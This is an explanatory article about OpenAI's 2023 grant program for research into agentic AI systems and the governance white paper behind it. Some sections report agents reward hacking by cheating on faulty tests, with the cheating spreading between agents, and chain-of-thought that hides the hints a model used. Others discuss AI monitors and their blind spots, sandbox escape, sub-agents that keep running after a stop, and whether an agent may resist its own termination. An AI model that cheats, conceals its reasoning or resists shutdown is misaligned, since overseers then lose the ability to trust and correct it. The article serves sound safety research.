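# OpenAI's December 2023 Grants for Research into Agentic AI Systems

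## The program and the white paper behind it

OpenAI opened a grant program called Research into Agentic AI Systems on 14 December 2023 and closed applications on 20 January 2024. It offered grants for outside research into the impacts of agentic AI systems, which can pursue complex goals with limited direct supervision, and into practices for making them safe. The program's public page, *Research into Agentic AI Systems* (2023, "the call"), listed grants of $10,000 to $100,000 each for projects lasting three to eight months.

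The call is brief and draws on a longer white paper, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, which Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI published the same month. The call takes its definition of agentic AI systems and most of its research questions from the paper. On OpenAI's website, the grant announcement appears directly below the paper's abstract. Applicants could understand the call without reading the paper, but they would have missed the purpose of the research.

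### Agenticness

Shavit and colleagues define a system's agenticness as the degree to which it can "adaptably achieve complex goals in ...". They break agenticness into four components and give an example of each.

- **Goal complexity** is how hard the system's goal would be for a human, and how wide a range of goals the system can achieve. A system that correctly answers analytical questions about both programming and law has more of it than a classifier that can only sort those questions into "law" and "programming".
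- **Environmental complexity** covers the conditions under which the system can succeed: whether they span several domains, involve several stakeholders, stretch over a long time or call for many outside tools. A program that plays any board game expertly ranks above one that plays only chess.
- **Adaptability** is how well the system copes with the unexpected. Human customer-service staff outdo an automated service that runs on fixed rules, because they can deal with a request nobody foresaw.
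- **Independent execution** is how far the system can reliably reach its goals without human help or supervision. A car with level 3 automation, which drives itself under certain circumstances, has more of it than a car that needs its driver throughout.

All four are matters of degree, and the white paper draws no line between "agents" and other systems. It describes GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, as able to complete only a limited range of real-world tasks, but avoids calling it a non-agent. Under the paper's definition, agenticness does not imply consciousness, self-motivation or a human-like manner, and it does not require a body. It is also conceptually separate from how well a system performs and how general its abilities are. The systems the paper discusses work towards goals that people set.

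A sliding scale doesn't specify where precautions should start, so people who need a cut-off have had to make their own. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents. Among other criteria, a system had to be able to make at least three tool calls (uses of outside software) reliably on its own, from a high-level task description. The white paper's vocabulary has nevertheless lasted. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) still cites independent execution, adaptability and goal complexity when it sets out what makes a system agentic. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) calls the definition useful but prefers another for business purposes. It argues that the products companies buy as "agentic AI" are distinguished less by autonomy and a difficult environment than by their position inside organizations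 full of other people and systems.

### Three parties and a plane ticket

The white paper divides responsibility among three main parties and illustrates them with a scheduling assistant that runs on OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building such applications. OpenAI is the **model developer** because it trained GPT-4, the model the assistant uses. OpenAI and an outside company share the role of **system deployer** because OpenAI serves the model and connects it to tools, while the outside company builds the interface and writes the model's standing instructions and the email template for invitations. The **user** is the customer who starts a session and says what needs scheduling.

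In practice, if the app company trains the model further on its own data, it may take on some of the model developer's duties too. Shavit and colleagues don't say how companies that share a role should split its responsibilities, which they consider beyond the paper's scope. That is a sizeable omission, since in their own example OpenAI fills one role completely and part of another.

"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems," the white paper behind the program, builds its case on a hypothetical mishap. A user who is not in Japan asks an AI assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. Several parties could have prevented this. The model developer could have made the system more reliable, and the system deployer could have required explicit approval before it acted. The user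 could have declined to give purchasing power to a system with a reputation for mistakes, and even the airline could have required a human's consent before selling the ticket. Each party can therefore blame the others, and in the worst case the blame falls on someone who could not reasonably have prevented the outcome.

Yonadav Shavit, one of the three lead authors, retold the story in *Practices for Governing Agentic Systems* (2024), a talk to the OpenAI Forum, the company's community for outside experts. In his version, the user asks for a California roll and ends up with a non-refundable $2,000 ticket. Shavit worried about incentives. When everyone could have acted differently, perhaps no one in particular feels responsible, and the fault stays unfixed.

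The white paper's remedy is to agree in advance on baseline practices that a prudent developer, deployer or user would follow as a matter of course. After a harm, one can then ask who departed from them. The paper calls for at least one human or legal entity to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, and suggests that an agreed baseline could be used in regulation, in insurance contracts and terms of use, or by courts deciding how much care a party owed. It mentions more radical schemes, such as legal personhood for agents combined with mandatory insurance, as other answers to the same problem. It makes no strong recommendations yet on how accountability should ultimately be structured.

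The argument is persuasive for cases like the cheesecake example, where each party has an obvious precaution it could have skipped. But if the developer, deployer and user all follow the baseline practices and the agent still buys the ticket, no party has deviated, and some further rule has to settle who pays. Agreed practices would therefore leave less room for the parties to blame one another, but they would not guarantee the accountable entity that the white paper calls for.

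The scheme also depends on being able to find out what each party did, and the evidence from deployed agents is discouraging. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their index, and only four of the 30 agents came with agent-specific safety evaluations.

### Why the practices come with open questions

Shavit and colleagues propose seven practices: evaluating whether an agent suits its task, limiting the actions it can take and requiring approval for some of them, setting safe default behaviors, making its activity understandable to people, monitoring it automatically, making its actions traceable to an accountable party, and ensuring that it can be interrupted.

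These practices are deliberately uncontroversial. Shavit told his audience that best practices "should not surprise anybody". But they are hard to state precisely enough to hold anyone to them. Most people would agree that a user should approve a large payment, but it is much harder to say which other actions need approval, or how to keep a busy user from approving everything unread. Until someone can, deployers have no clear standard to meet and courts have none to apply. The white paper therefore follows each practice with open questions that its authors say must be addressed before anyone can codify the practices. Many of these questions involve trade-offs between safety and privacy, convenience, low cost or other things people want.

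"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" presents its list of practices as partial. It offers none for protecting agents from hijacking by attackers, although it describes this as a likely significant challenge. It also avoids recommending ways to train a model to follow its user's goals, because those methods were changing too quickly. It says that even all seven practices together would not fully mitigate the risks of the systems of 2023, let alone catastrophic risks from more advanced AI.

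The white paper says of the open questions that "AI developers cannot answer these questions alone, nor should they", but it does not develop the point much. Shavit gave more of the reasoning in his talk. He said that OpenAI does not know the answers and is only one of several parties, since it is not the user and in many cases is not the system deployer either, which explains the "cannot". As for "should not", his view was that a baseline works only if all the parties believe that the others expect it of them, which calls for a conversation across society. Another reason, which he did not give, is that a developer that wrote the baseline by itself would be choosing the standard for judging its own conduct.

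Shavit went straight from this to the grants, saying that his colleague "Rosie", presumably the co-author Rosie Campbell, had led a program to fund research on the paper's questions. In the call, OpenAI also asked for research on "the issues raised in our paper". This stated reason for seeking outside research fits the paper's argument well. It is not on record whether OpenAI had other motives, such as goodwill or influence over the coming rules.

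Others have since tried to write down parts of the baseline. In January 2026 Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, announced a governance framework for organizations that deploy agents (*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). Under the framework, organizations should limit agents' autonomy and access to tools, and define checkpoints that require human approval. According to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq, the framework also calls for a clear allocation of responsibilities along the chain of organizations behind an agent. The framework clearly resembles the white paper but may not derive from it, since anyone who starts from the same worries would probably arrive at a similar list. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends the Singapore framework and three other guides, but still describes the governance of even a single agent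 as "not an easy or solved problem".

### The Superalignment Fast Grants

On the day the call opened, OpenAI also announced a much larger program, the *Superalignment Fast Grants*. OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, put up $10 million for technical research on keeping superhuman AI systems aligned (acting as people intend) and safe. OpenAI believed superintelligence could arrive within ten years. Its usual alignment method relied on human feedback, which it expected to fail once models produced work too complicated for people to judge, such as a million lines of intricate code.

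OpenAI offered grants of $100,000 to $2 million to academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers. Graduate students could apply for a one-year, $150,000 fellowship, half for a stipend and half for computing and research costs. Applications closed on 18 February 2024. OpenAI asked recipients for a short progress email each quarter and expected them to make their results public at the end, according to its answers to applicants' questions.

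The largest agentic grant was the same size as the smallest Superalignment grant. For the Superalignment program, OpenAI sought machine-learning research relevant to models that did not exist yet: how a strong model generalizes from a weaker supervisor, what happens inside a model, and how AI can help people check the output of other AI. For the agentic program, it asked for work that could influence the development of agents within about the next 12 months, and it welcomed social and economic questions alongside technical ones. No one is listed as both an author of the white paper and a contributor to the Superalignment announcement.

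The two programs overlapped slightly. Both covered the use of AI to oversee AI and the question of whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. A researcher working on either topic could reasonably have considered both programs.

Some of the press nevertheless treated the agentic AI grants and the Superalignment grants as one program. The clearest case is Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is paying researchers to stop superintelligent AI from going rogue*, which described the agentic grants as "part of the Superalignment grants" and said "agentic AI systems" was OpenAI's name for superintelligent AI. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Says It Will Pay Researchers To Make Superintelligent AI Systems Safe* also equated the two terms and switched from one program to the other without saying so. CIO Dive was more careful, but it ended its story on the $10 million Superalignment grants with a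 quotation from the agents white paper and did not mention that the paper belonged to a separate effort.

Equating the two is wrong by the white paper's own definitions, because the paper separates agenticness from performance and uses a shopping assistant and a meeting scheduler as its running examples. The mistake was also avoidable, since *OpenAI research grants* (2023), a notice to researchers at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, listed the two programs one after the other, each with its own amounts and deadline.

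The mix-up can still mislead anyone who looks into the program's history. The white paper came from OpenAI's policy research group, not its Superalignment team, so the disbanding of that team in May 2024, which Quartz reported, is no evidence about the agentic grants. OpenAI's call gave the range for a single agentic grant but no total for the program, and the $10 million should not be taken as its budget.

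## Who could apply, what was offered and how to apply

Anyone could apply. OpenAI published no requirements about nationality, qualifications or employer, although it "particularly" welcomed academic, nonprofit and independent researchers. The only stated exclusion was funding for commercial products. A company could presumably still apply for a grant to do research.

The published terms did not clearly rule out research that might later become a product. *SociaLLM*, a post on the forum LessWrong, outlined a language model that would keep track of each person in a conversation. Its author planned to apply for one of the grants, arguing that the design could help people detect deception by agents, and said the project might become a startup if it succeeded.

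### Money and time

OpenAI offered grants of $10,000 to $100,000, depending on the scope of the proposal. It said it might also provide API credits (prepaid access to its models for use in software), subscriptions to ChatGPT Plus (the paid version of its chatbot), or other services that would help the research.

The smallest grant comes to about $3,300 a month over the minimum of three months, and the largest comes to $12,500 a month over the maximum of eight. That is enough for one or two people working with existing models, but not for training a large new one. A commenter on *SociaLLM* made this objection and suggested adapting an existing model instead. Meta had needed 3.3 million hours of chip time to train its Llama 2 models, and at about $1 an hour, the commenter estimated that the proposed model would cost $3.3 million to $33 million.

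Applications opened at noon Pacific time on 14 December and closed about 37 days later, at 9 pm on 20 January. OpenAI said it would notify selected applicants on 9 February, 20 days after the deadline. The application period included Christmas and New Year, which was awkward for anyone who needed a university office to approve a budget. UMBC posted its notice to researchers on 26 December, 25 days before the deadline, which it gave as midnight Eastern time (9 pm Pacific).

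The schedule was not unusually tight for OpenAI. *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), its call for experiments in letting the public decide how AI should behave, gave applicants 30 days to apply and OpenAI the same 20 days to decide.

Selection on 9 February did not guarantee funding, because it was still "pending compliance checks". OpenAI did not describe the checks.

### How OpenAI said it would judge proposals

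OpenAI's main criterion was whether an applicant could "produce actionable research that addresses the impacts and risks of agentic systems". It listed four considerations: relevance to its areas of interest, the proposed methodology, the applicants' background and skills, and alignment with its mission. It did not say how it would weight them.

Mission is the vaguest of the four criteria. On the front page of its grants website, OpenAI defines its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". Almost any safety researcher could claim to serve that aim. This criterion therefore probably did little to separate good proposals from bad ones, though it left OpenAI plenty of discretion.

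Skills looked like a more serious hurdle, at least for *SociaLLM*, whose author had no experience training deep-learning models and expected "a likely rejection" if applying alone. The author advertised for a co-investigator with technical experience, preferably someone in academia, at a nonprofit or working independently. It isn't known whether an application followed.

OpenAI preferred research that could influence agents within about 12 months. This favored work that developers could use quickly, such as a reliability test, a better approval screen or a way to stop an agent halfway through a task. It counted against slow theoretical work, studies that had to follow workers for years and projects that first needed a new kind of model. But it was only a preference, and OpenAI also welcomed economic questions, so a labor economist could have applied with a smaller question that could be answered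 in eight months.

### An invented proposal

In this invented proposal, a university psychologist and a software developer want to spend six months testing whether people catch harmful actions when an AI assistant asks them to approve each step. They build a simulated assistant and recruit 1,000 people online. Each participant reads a short list of things the assistant must not do, then answers 30 requests for approval, six of which are for actions on the list.

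The researchers randomly assign each participant to one of four approval screens. The first only describes the action. The second also states its consequences plainly. The third has the same description as the first but makes the participant wait ten seconds before approving, and the fourth includes both the consequences and the wait.

The proposal is relevant because it addresses how to give users enough context and how to stop approval from becoming a "rubber stamp", both problems that Shavit and colleagues raise.

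Its methodology is sound because random assignment lets the researchers attribute differences in behavior to the screens. They would also count harmless actions refused as mistakes, as well as harmful ones approved, because if they counted only harmful approvals, a screen that frightened people into refusing everything would get a perfect score.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 unpaid volunteers to make 12 approval decisions each. Participants approved 55% of unsafe requests when they saw a conventional prompt, and 24.2% when the screen explained the combined effect of the pending action and the steps before it. Approval of legitimate requests also fell, from 91.7% to 85.8%.

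But most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the benefit of organizing it better was uncertain. Compared with a chronological log of the same facts, the best screen cut unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point cut to a 3.8-point increase. Only 20 people had used each screen, while the invented study would have 250. That is a good argument for paying for the larger sample, because it would narrow such an interval from about 23 points wide to about 7, if most of the uncertainty came from differences between participants.

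Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, analyzed data from 113 people who supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve or reject every action still approved 40.3% of the ones that went beyond the task.

That figure is not quite an error rate. Of the 34 people in this group, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome, while only seven let it announce publicly that they were traveling. The invented study therefore gives participants an explicit list of forbidden actions, so that approving one is clearly a mistake.

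On background and skills, the psychologist has run online experiments and the developer has built software that uses language models. On mission, the applicants could argue that people will rely on human approval to control much more capable systems, so it is worth knowing when that approval fails.

The results would be actionable because a system deployer could change its approval screen as soon as it saw them. If the team began on 1 March 2024, three weeks after notification, it would finish at the end of August, well within 12 months of the program's launch. An eight-month project starting the same day would finish at the end of October.

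### What $100,000 would buy

Universities often add overhead, a percentage of a project's direct costs that pays for buildings and administration. At a 50% rate, a $100,000 grant provides $66,667 for the research and $33,333, or a third of the total, for the university. The table shows a hypothetical team requesting the maximum grant, with assumed wages.

| Cost | No overhead | 50% overhead |
|---|---:|---:|
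| University overhead | $0 | $33,333 |
| Psychologist, full time for six months | $48,000 | $48,000 |
| Developer, half time at $5,000 a month | $30,000 (six months) | $5,000 (one month) |
| 1,000 participants | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| Model use, ethics review and other costs | $13,000 | $4,667 |
| **Total** | **$100,000** | **$100,000** |

Paying participants is cheap. The recruitment platform Prolific recommends at least $12 an hour. At that rate, half an hour each for 1,000 people costs $6,000, and the table includes another $3,000 for the platform's fee. Yan paid more, $10 for a session of about 11 minutes, and received 121 complete submissions in two days. Even at that price, 1,000 people would cost $10,000 before fees.

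Overhead therefore mostly reduces the money for staff. At a 50% rate, the team keeps its full sample but loses five of the developer's six months, so it would have to use a much simpler simulation. API credits from OpenAI could reduce what the team spends on model use, but they would not replace the developer.

Applicants at universities might also have asked their university to charge less overhead. According to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2025), the overhead rate on its grants has averaged 27% to 28%, with many institutions above 50%, but private foundations usually pay far less. In one analysis it cites, 67 of 72 universities were willing to accept grants with no overhead. Three, including the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Michigan, refused to go below their federal rate. NIH used these figures to argue for paying less overhead itself, so it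 had a reason to pick striking ones. Still, they suggest that many university applicants could have negotiated. Independent researchers had no university to pay and could have spent the whole grant on the work.

### How the same idea could fail

If the team instead proposed to survey 1,000 people about how much they trust AI assistants and whether they would notice a harmful request, the subject would still be relevant. But the survey would not answer the question, because how much control people feel they have is a poor guide to what they actually allow. Yan also tested a system in which users set rules in advance. It blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than asking users about every action, yet participants' ratings of their control did not differ reliably between the two.

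The survey would also be hard to act on. If 70% of respondents said they felt confident, a deployer would still not know what to change on its approval screen. The applicants' skills would count for less too, since a survey doesn't require a developer who can build a realistic simulation. An appeal to OpenAI's mission could hardly make up for these faults. If the team asked for money to finish an approval app that it meant to sell, the proposal would also fall under the ban on commercial products.

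OpenAI published no assessments of real proposals, so this is a reading of its criteria and not a record of how it applied them.

### What the published terms left out

OpenAI did not give a total budget or say how many grants it planned to award, so applicants could not estimate their chances or judge whether asking for less money would improve them.

It also gave no rule on overhead, although up to a third of the grant in the invented budget could depend on one. In the separate Superalignment program, OpenAI limited universities' overhead to 10% of direct costs, which would leave about $90,900 of a $100,000 grant for research. Nothing published shows that the same limit applied to the agentic grants.

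Applicants could not tell from the page whether they had to publish, whether OpenAI could see or delay their findings, or who would own any software they wrote. These questions matter more here than for most funders because the research could produce standards for judging OpenAI's own products. OpenAI also did not name the reviewers or say whether they would include anyone from outside the company.

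OpenAI had published more detail seven months earlier in its call on democratic inputs, which announced ten grants of $100,000 each, required a public report and open-source code, and referred applicants to a set of grant terms. It also gave such details later, for example in *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026), which includes a total budget and an overhead limit. The agentic program may have had equally detailed rules in its application form or grant agreement, but not on its public page.

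The application form was behind a login, and no public copy is known. It probably ran on SurveyMonkey Apply, an outside service that requires an account, since OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application* sends applicants there. OpenAI's *Industrial Policy Grants* (2026), a later call on the same grants website, lists its questions and word limits, but these don't show what applicants had to fill in for the 2023 agentic program.

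## The research questions the call invited

The call listed eight areas of interest. Seven match the practices in the white paper by Shavit and colleagues, and the eighth covers indirect effects on society. OpenAI did not say what would count as a good answer in any area, but the white paper describes the problems in enough detail to give a fair idea. Researchers have since studied most of the questions, though the program did not necessarily fund their work.

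### Suitability for the task

Before anyone relies on an agent for a job, the system deployer or the user should find out whether it can do that job reliably. This is hard because agents often have to get a long series of actions right, and rare errors add up.

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 60% chance (0.99^50) of completing a 50-step task, if its errors are independent and a single error ruins the task. To complete 99% of such tasks, it would have to get each step right 99.98% of the time.

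Demonstrating that kind of reliability takes a lot of testing. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure, so 300 clean trials only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, after *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the same rule for drug trials in which no patient had a side effect. If each trial was a single step, the agent could still fail about four in ten 50-step tasks, because a 1% chance of error applies at every step.

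OpenAI asked how to evaluate whether an agent suits a given use, and how to determine whether it meets a reliability threshold, particularly in critical domains. One shortcut is to test each subtask separately. Shavit and colleagues mention a company that did this with an agent for troubleshooting Amazon's cloud service, testing its information gathering, calculations and reasoning. Such tests can reveal where an agent is weak, but they do not show whether the whole chain works.

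An agent tested on a single subtask usually starts from correct inputs, but in real use it starts from its own earlier output, including any mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running sum and planted errors in the record of their earlier answers. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the models made. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect, so it may matter less for current agents.

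An agent can also fail when it passes results from one subtask to the next. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had a model compute a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint of a text, through 196 dependent tool calls. When the tools were ordinary, exact software, the model caused the wrong answers, most often by mixing up the order of the four numbers it had to carry forward.

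The success rate in their results also depends heavily on which runs one counts. The model returned the right hash in 21 of the 34 runs that produced one, or 62%. Another 71 runs produced no hash, and counting them as failures lowers the rate to 20%, although some were aborted development runs. If the model were 99% accurate at each step, the expected success rate would be 14%.

A useful answer would therefore involve testing whole tasks in conditions close to real use, enough times to support the claimed threshold. 300 error-free runs of a 50-step task contain 15,000 steps. Testing steps separately would take about 15,000 step tests to support the same claim, and would still require assuming that errors are independent.

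An agent's average success rate also doesn't show how consistently it succeeds. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models and ran each task five times. Agents that could solve a task often failed to do so consistently, and many did worse when the instructions were reworded. Reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases. How much this matters depends on how the agent is used. An agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be too unreliable to replace a person but still be a good assistant if that person checks its work.

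### Limits on actions and human approval

When testing cannot establish whether an agent is reliable, the system deployer can restrict its action-space, the set of actions it is able or allowed to take. Shavit and colleagues think it may be prudent to rule out some actions entirely, such as controlling weapons. For others, such as making a large irreversible payment, the deployer can require the user's consent first. Bans can be hard to enforce because an agent that is allowed to send email could persuade someone else to take the forbidden action.

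The call invited research on when an action should require explicit approval and how designers can give users enough context to decide. The white paper makes the first question more exact by tying the need for approval to the agent's measured reliability on the task. Suppose an agent buys the wrong ticket once in 1,000 purchases and each mistake costs $2,000. The expected loss is $2 per purchase. If users catch 60% of the mistakes, about the share of overreaching actions that participants stopped in Yan's experiment, asking for approval saves $1.20 per purchase. If the agent errs only once in 100,000 purchases, asking saves about a cent, and the prompt mostly trains users to click "yes". Averages are a poor guide for catastrophic actions, though, so a sensible rule might require approval for those regardless of the agent's record.

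To set such a rule, researchers would have to measure how often people catch bad actions, which the approval rate alone doesn't show. According to Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of its coding agent's permission prompts. Anthropic used the figure to argue that manual review can become habitual. That may well be right, but if 97% of the requests were harmless, perfectly careful users would have approved just as many.

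*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives a good example of an approval prompt that lacks context. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in the script.

### Default behaviors

People rarely tell an assistant everything that matters to them. Model developers can give agents common-sense defaults, such as assuming that users would rather not spend money or choosing the least disruptive way to reach a goal. They can also train agents to ask when unsure, although frequent questions are tiresome and may draw out private information.

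OpenAI asked which behaviors and assumptions to build into agents for safety. Deciding what an agent should do when sensible defaults conflict is harder than listing them, and that question appears in the white paper but not in the call. If the cheapest flour comes from a shop that demands the user's phone number, the agent has to choose between saving money and protecting the user's privacy, and asking the user takes up their attention. A useful study would compare several sets of defaults on tasks that the researchers had not used to design them, counting the harms each set prevented, the unfinished tasks and the unnecessary questions.

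Agents could also tell people by default that they are dealing with an AI, but this default appears to be uncommon. Staufer and colleagues found no documented default on disclosure for 21 of the 30 agents in their index, though some of those agents may still disclose that they are AI. Companies that sell platforms for building agents generally leave disclosure to their business customers.

### Legibility

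Legibility is how well people can see and understand an agent's actions and reasoning. Agents based on language models can write out their reasoning as a chain of thought in ordinary language, and a user who reads it may notice a wrong goal before the agent acts on it. But the text may not reflect how the model reached its decision, in which case reading it creates false confidence. Asking the agent to explain itself afterwards is no better, because the agent is likely to make up a plausible explanation.

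OpenAI wanted ways to make agents' reasoning and communication visible, ensure that the visible reasoning is faithful to the logic the agent used, and help users spot mistakes. To test faithfulness, researchers need cases where they know what influenced the answer, so they often put a hint in the question. If the hint changes the model's answer but the written reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning has left out a cause of the answer.

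The results so far are discouraging. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) cites experiments by Chen and colleagues in which models disclosed their use of a hint well under 20% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes work that detected it through contradictions, such as a model answering "yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X.

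According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), earlier researchers noted that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. If so, written reasoning should be more useful for catching an agent that has to plan a complicated harmful act than one that makes a quick, biased choice.

Even faithful reasoning is of little use to a user who must read thousands of words of it for every action. Shavit and colleagues suggest giving users a ledger of the agent's actions and its reasons for them. Researchers could test such a ledger by planting mistakes in it and counting how many a user finds in a few minutes.

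### Automatic monitoring

When the user has no time to read an agent's reasoning and actions, a second AI system can check them against the user's goals and raise an alarm if something looks wrong. Using the same model for both jobs can double the computing cost, while a smaller monitor is cheaper but may miss more. The two systems may also share weaknesses, so that whatever misleads the agent also misleads the monitor. Monitoring also raises privacy concerns because a deployer may have to keep sensitive records, and governments could use it as a means of control.

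In the call, OpenAI asked how to solve the practical and technical problems, which failures to watch for and when human oversight is still necessary. An answer would have to include how often a monitor raises false alarms, because harmful actions are presumably rare. If 100 out of 100,000 actions are harmful, a monitor that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise 95 true alarms and 999 false ones. Reviewers will find a real problem in about one in twelve alarms and will never see five of the harmful actions. Researchers would also have to test the monitor on kinds of failure its designers did not anticipate.

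When agents work together, one agent's failure may spread to others even after it is caught. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the team's shared record, nearly always labeled "rejected", then cheated too. Deployers may therefore need to hide rejected work from other agents.

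### Attributability

When someone uses an agent to run a scam, the victim may be unable to find out who is behind it. Shavit and colleagues suggest giving each running agent a unique identifier that links it to its user, rather like a business registration. Banks and shops could require the identifier before a high-stakes transaction, while many other uses could stay anonymous. The identifier would not help people who never deal with the agent that harms them, such as the victims of a hacker who used an agent to develop an attack.

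OpenAI asked how to make robust identity verification practical, or what other attribution methods might work. Human identity checks rely on something a person is, has or knows, and on the fact that nobody can copy the person. Agents lack this basis for identification, and according to *AI Identity* (2026), the alternative is to verify each short-lived running copy and link it cryptographically to the people or organizations it acts for.

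A workable identification scheme would have to resist forgery and theft of identifiers, work across many companies and reveal as little as possible about users. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the user's identity and release it when needed, much as internet providers share customer information in criminal investigations. They leave open who should be able to request it and under what conditions.

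Identification was inconsistent at the end of 2025. Staufer and colleagues found that seven of their 30 agents published stable identifiers that websites could check, while six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically. The signature proves that a request came from ChatGPT Agent but does not by itself identify the user. Payment systems have gone further. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a Google protocol in which a signed mandate records the user's authorization for a particular transaction. There is still no common system, and according to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), agent platforms increasingly issue identifiers in their own formats.

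### Interruptibility

If a user stops an agent after it has invited only two of the five people needed for a meeting, those two will expect a meeting that may never happen. Shavit and colleagues propose that agents prepare a fallback in advance, such as a script to warn the two invitees, which would also help if the agent crashed. But fallbacks grow more complicated as tasks do, and carrying one out may eventually require another agent.

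The call's only question here was how to preserve a graceful fallback when an agent is stopped, including partway through a series of actions. Researchers could test an answer by stopping the agent after each step and checking what it leaves behind. They should also interrupt the fallback itself and include actions that no script can reverse, such as sending money to a stranger.

Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of their 30 agents. Four had no documented stop option even though they act autonomously, and on some business platforms the only choice is to stop every agent at once. These figures only cover whether a stop control exists. That is a much lower standard than a graceful fallback, because stopping an agent would not help the two people with invitations.

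### Indirect effects

OpenAI named several indirect effects of agentic AI systems but asked no specific questions about them. It invited research on how to prepare for these effects, or for others that the white paper does not discuss. Indirect effects result from many people using many agents, so making each agent safer would not necessarily remove them.

**Labor displacement.** Agents could take on work that was too irregular for earlier automation. Workers might become more productive, lose their jobs, or keep them on worse terms because their skills are no longer rare. A useful study would have to track pay, employment, and the effects on people who lack access to the technology, because a count of the tasks that agents can do would not distinguish between these outcomes.

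**Adoption races and over-reliance.** A software company that suspects a rival of letting agents write code unsupervised may do the same to keep up, even if both would prefer to check the code first. Research would have to identify something that lets both hold back, such as a testing standard their customers insist on. The white paper treats over-reliance as a consequence of these races, while the call lists it separately. Over-reliance is probably the easiest of the indirect effects to study in eight months, since researchers can give people an agent with a known error rate and see whether they check its work often enough.

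**Offense-defense balance.** Agents give attackers an advantage if they multiply cyberattacks while people still have to respond to each one, but they give defenders an advantage if they make detection and response easier than attacking. Research has to measure what both sides can do with agents to show which has gained.

**Correlated failures.** Shavit and colleagues imagine a loan-approval chatbot that fails 1% of the time, with a few employees to handle those cases. At 1,000 applications a day, the employees handle ten, but if a fault takes the whole chatbot down, they face all 1,000. Different companies' agents can also fail together, especially if they use the same model. Staufer and colleagues found that almost all of the 30 agents they studied relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Researchers could measure how often agents fail together and compare that with the rate expected by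 chance. Two agents that each fail on 1% of cases should both fail on one case in 10,000 if their failures are independent, but on one in 100 if they always fail together.

Failures can also pass from agent to agent. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest, but no agent in the networks cheated on a second problem. The effect also varied by model. In smaller teams, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted.

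### What the call left out

The white paper contains 36 bulleted open questions, some of them double. The call had 12 questions on the same practices.

| Area | White paper | Call | A question missing from the call |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Training | 1 | 0 | Which harms can developers prevent mainly through training? |
| Suitability | 6 | 2 | Which dangerous capabilities must companies test for? |
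| Limits and approval | 6 | 2 | How can one test a sandbox without risking an escape? |
| Default behaviors | 3 | 1 | How do developer and deployer share responsibility? |
| Legibility | 6 | 2 | Should agents have to reason in natural language? |
| Monitoring | 4 | 3 | How can a monitor detect harms that nobody has foreseen? |
| Attributability | 2 | 1 | Could internet certificate authorities help verify agents? |
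| Interruptibility | 8 | 1 | May an agent ever prevent its own termination? |

The call leaves out training, perhaps because that is mainly a matter for model developers such as OpenAI. It also leaves out the division of responsibility, which is more surprising because the topic comes up repeatedly in the white paper. For example, if a model developer builds in a default that causes harm in an agent the developer didn't anticipate, it is unclear whether the developer or the system deployer should be responsible. Shavit and colleagues also ask which evaluations the developer should carry out, and who is responsible when nobody can stop a harmful agent.

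The call left out more of the white paper's detail on interruptibility than on any other topic. An agent can start other agents, called sub-agents, to do parts of its work, and these may keep running after the user stops the original agent. The white paper includes the question of how deployers can make sure users can stop them all. Chan and colleagues later suggested identifiers that link sub-agents to the agent that created them, which would at least make them easier to find.

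Shavit and colleagues lean towards making shutdown an agent's first priority, with a possible exception for an agent that is helping in a life-threatening emergency. But the agent might then have to judge what counts as an emergency, perhaps just when the user has decided that its judgment is faulty.

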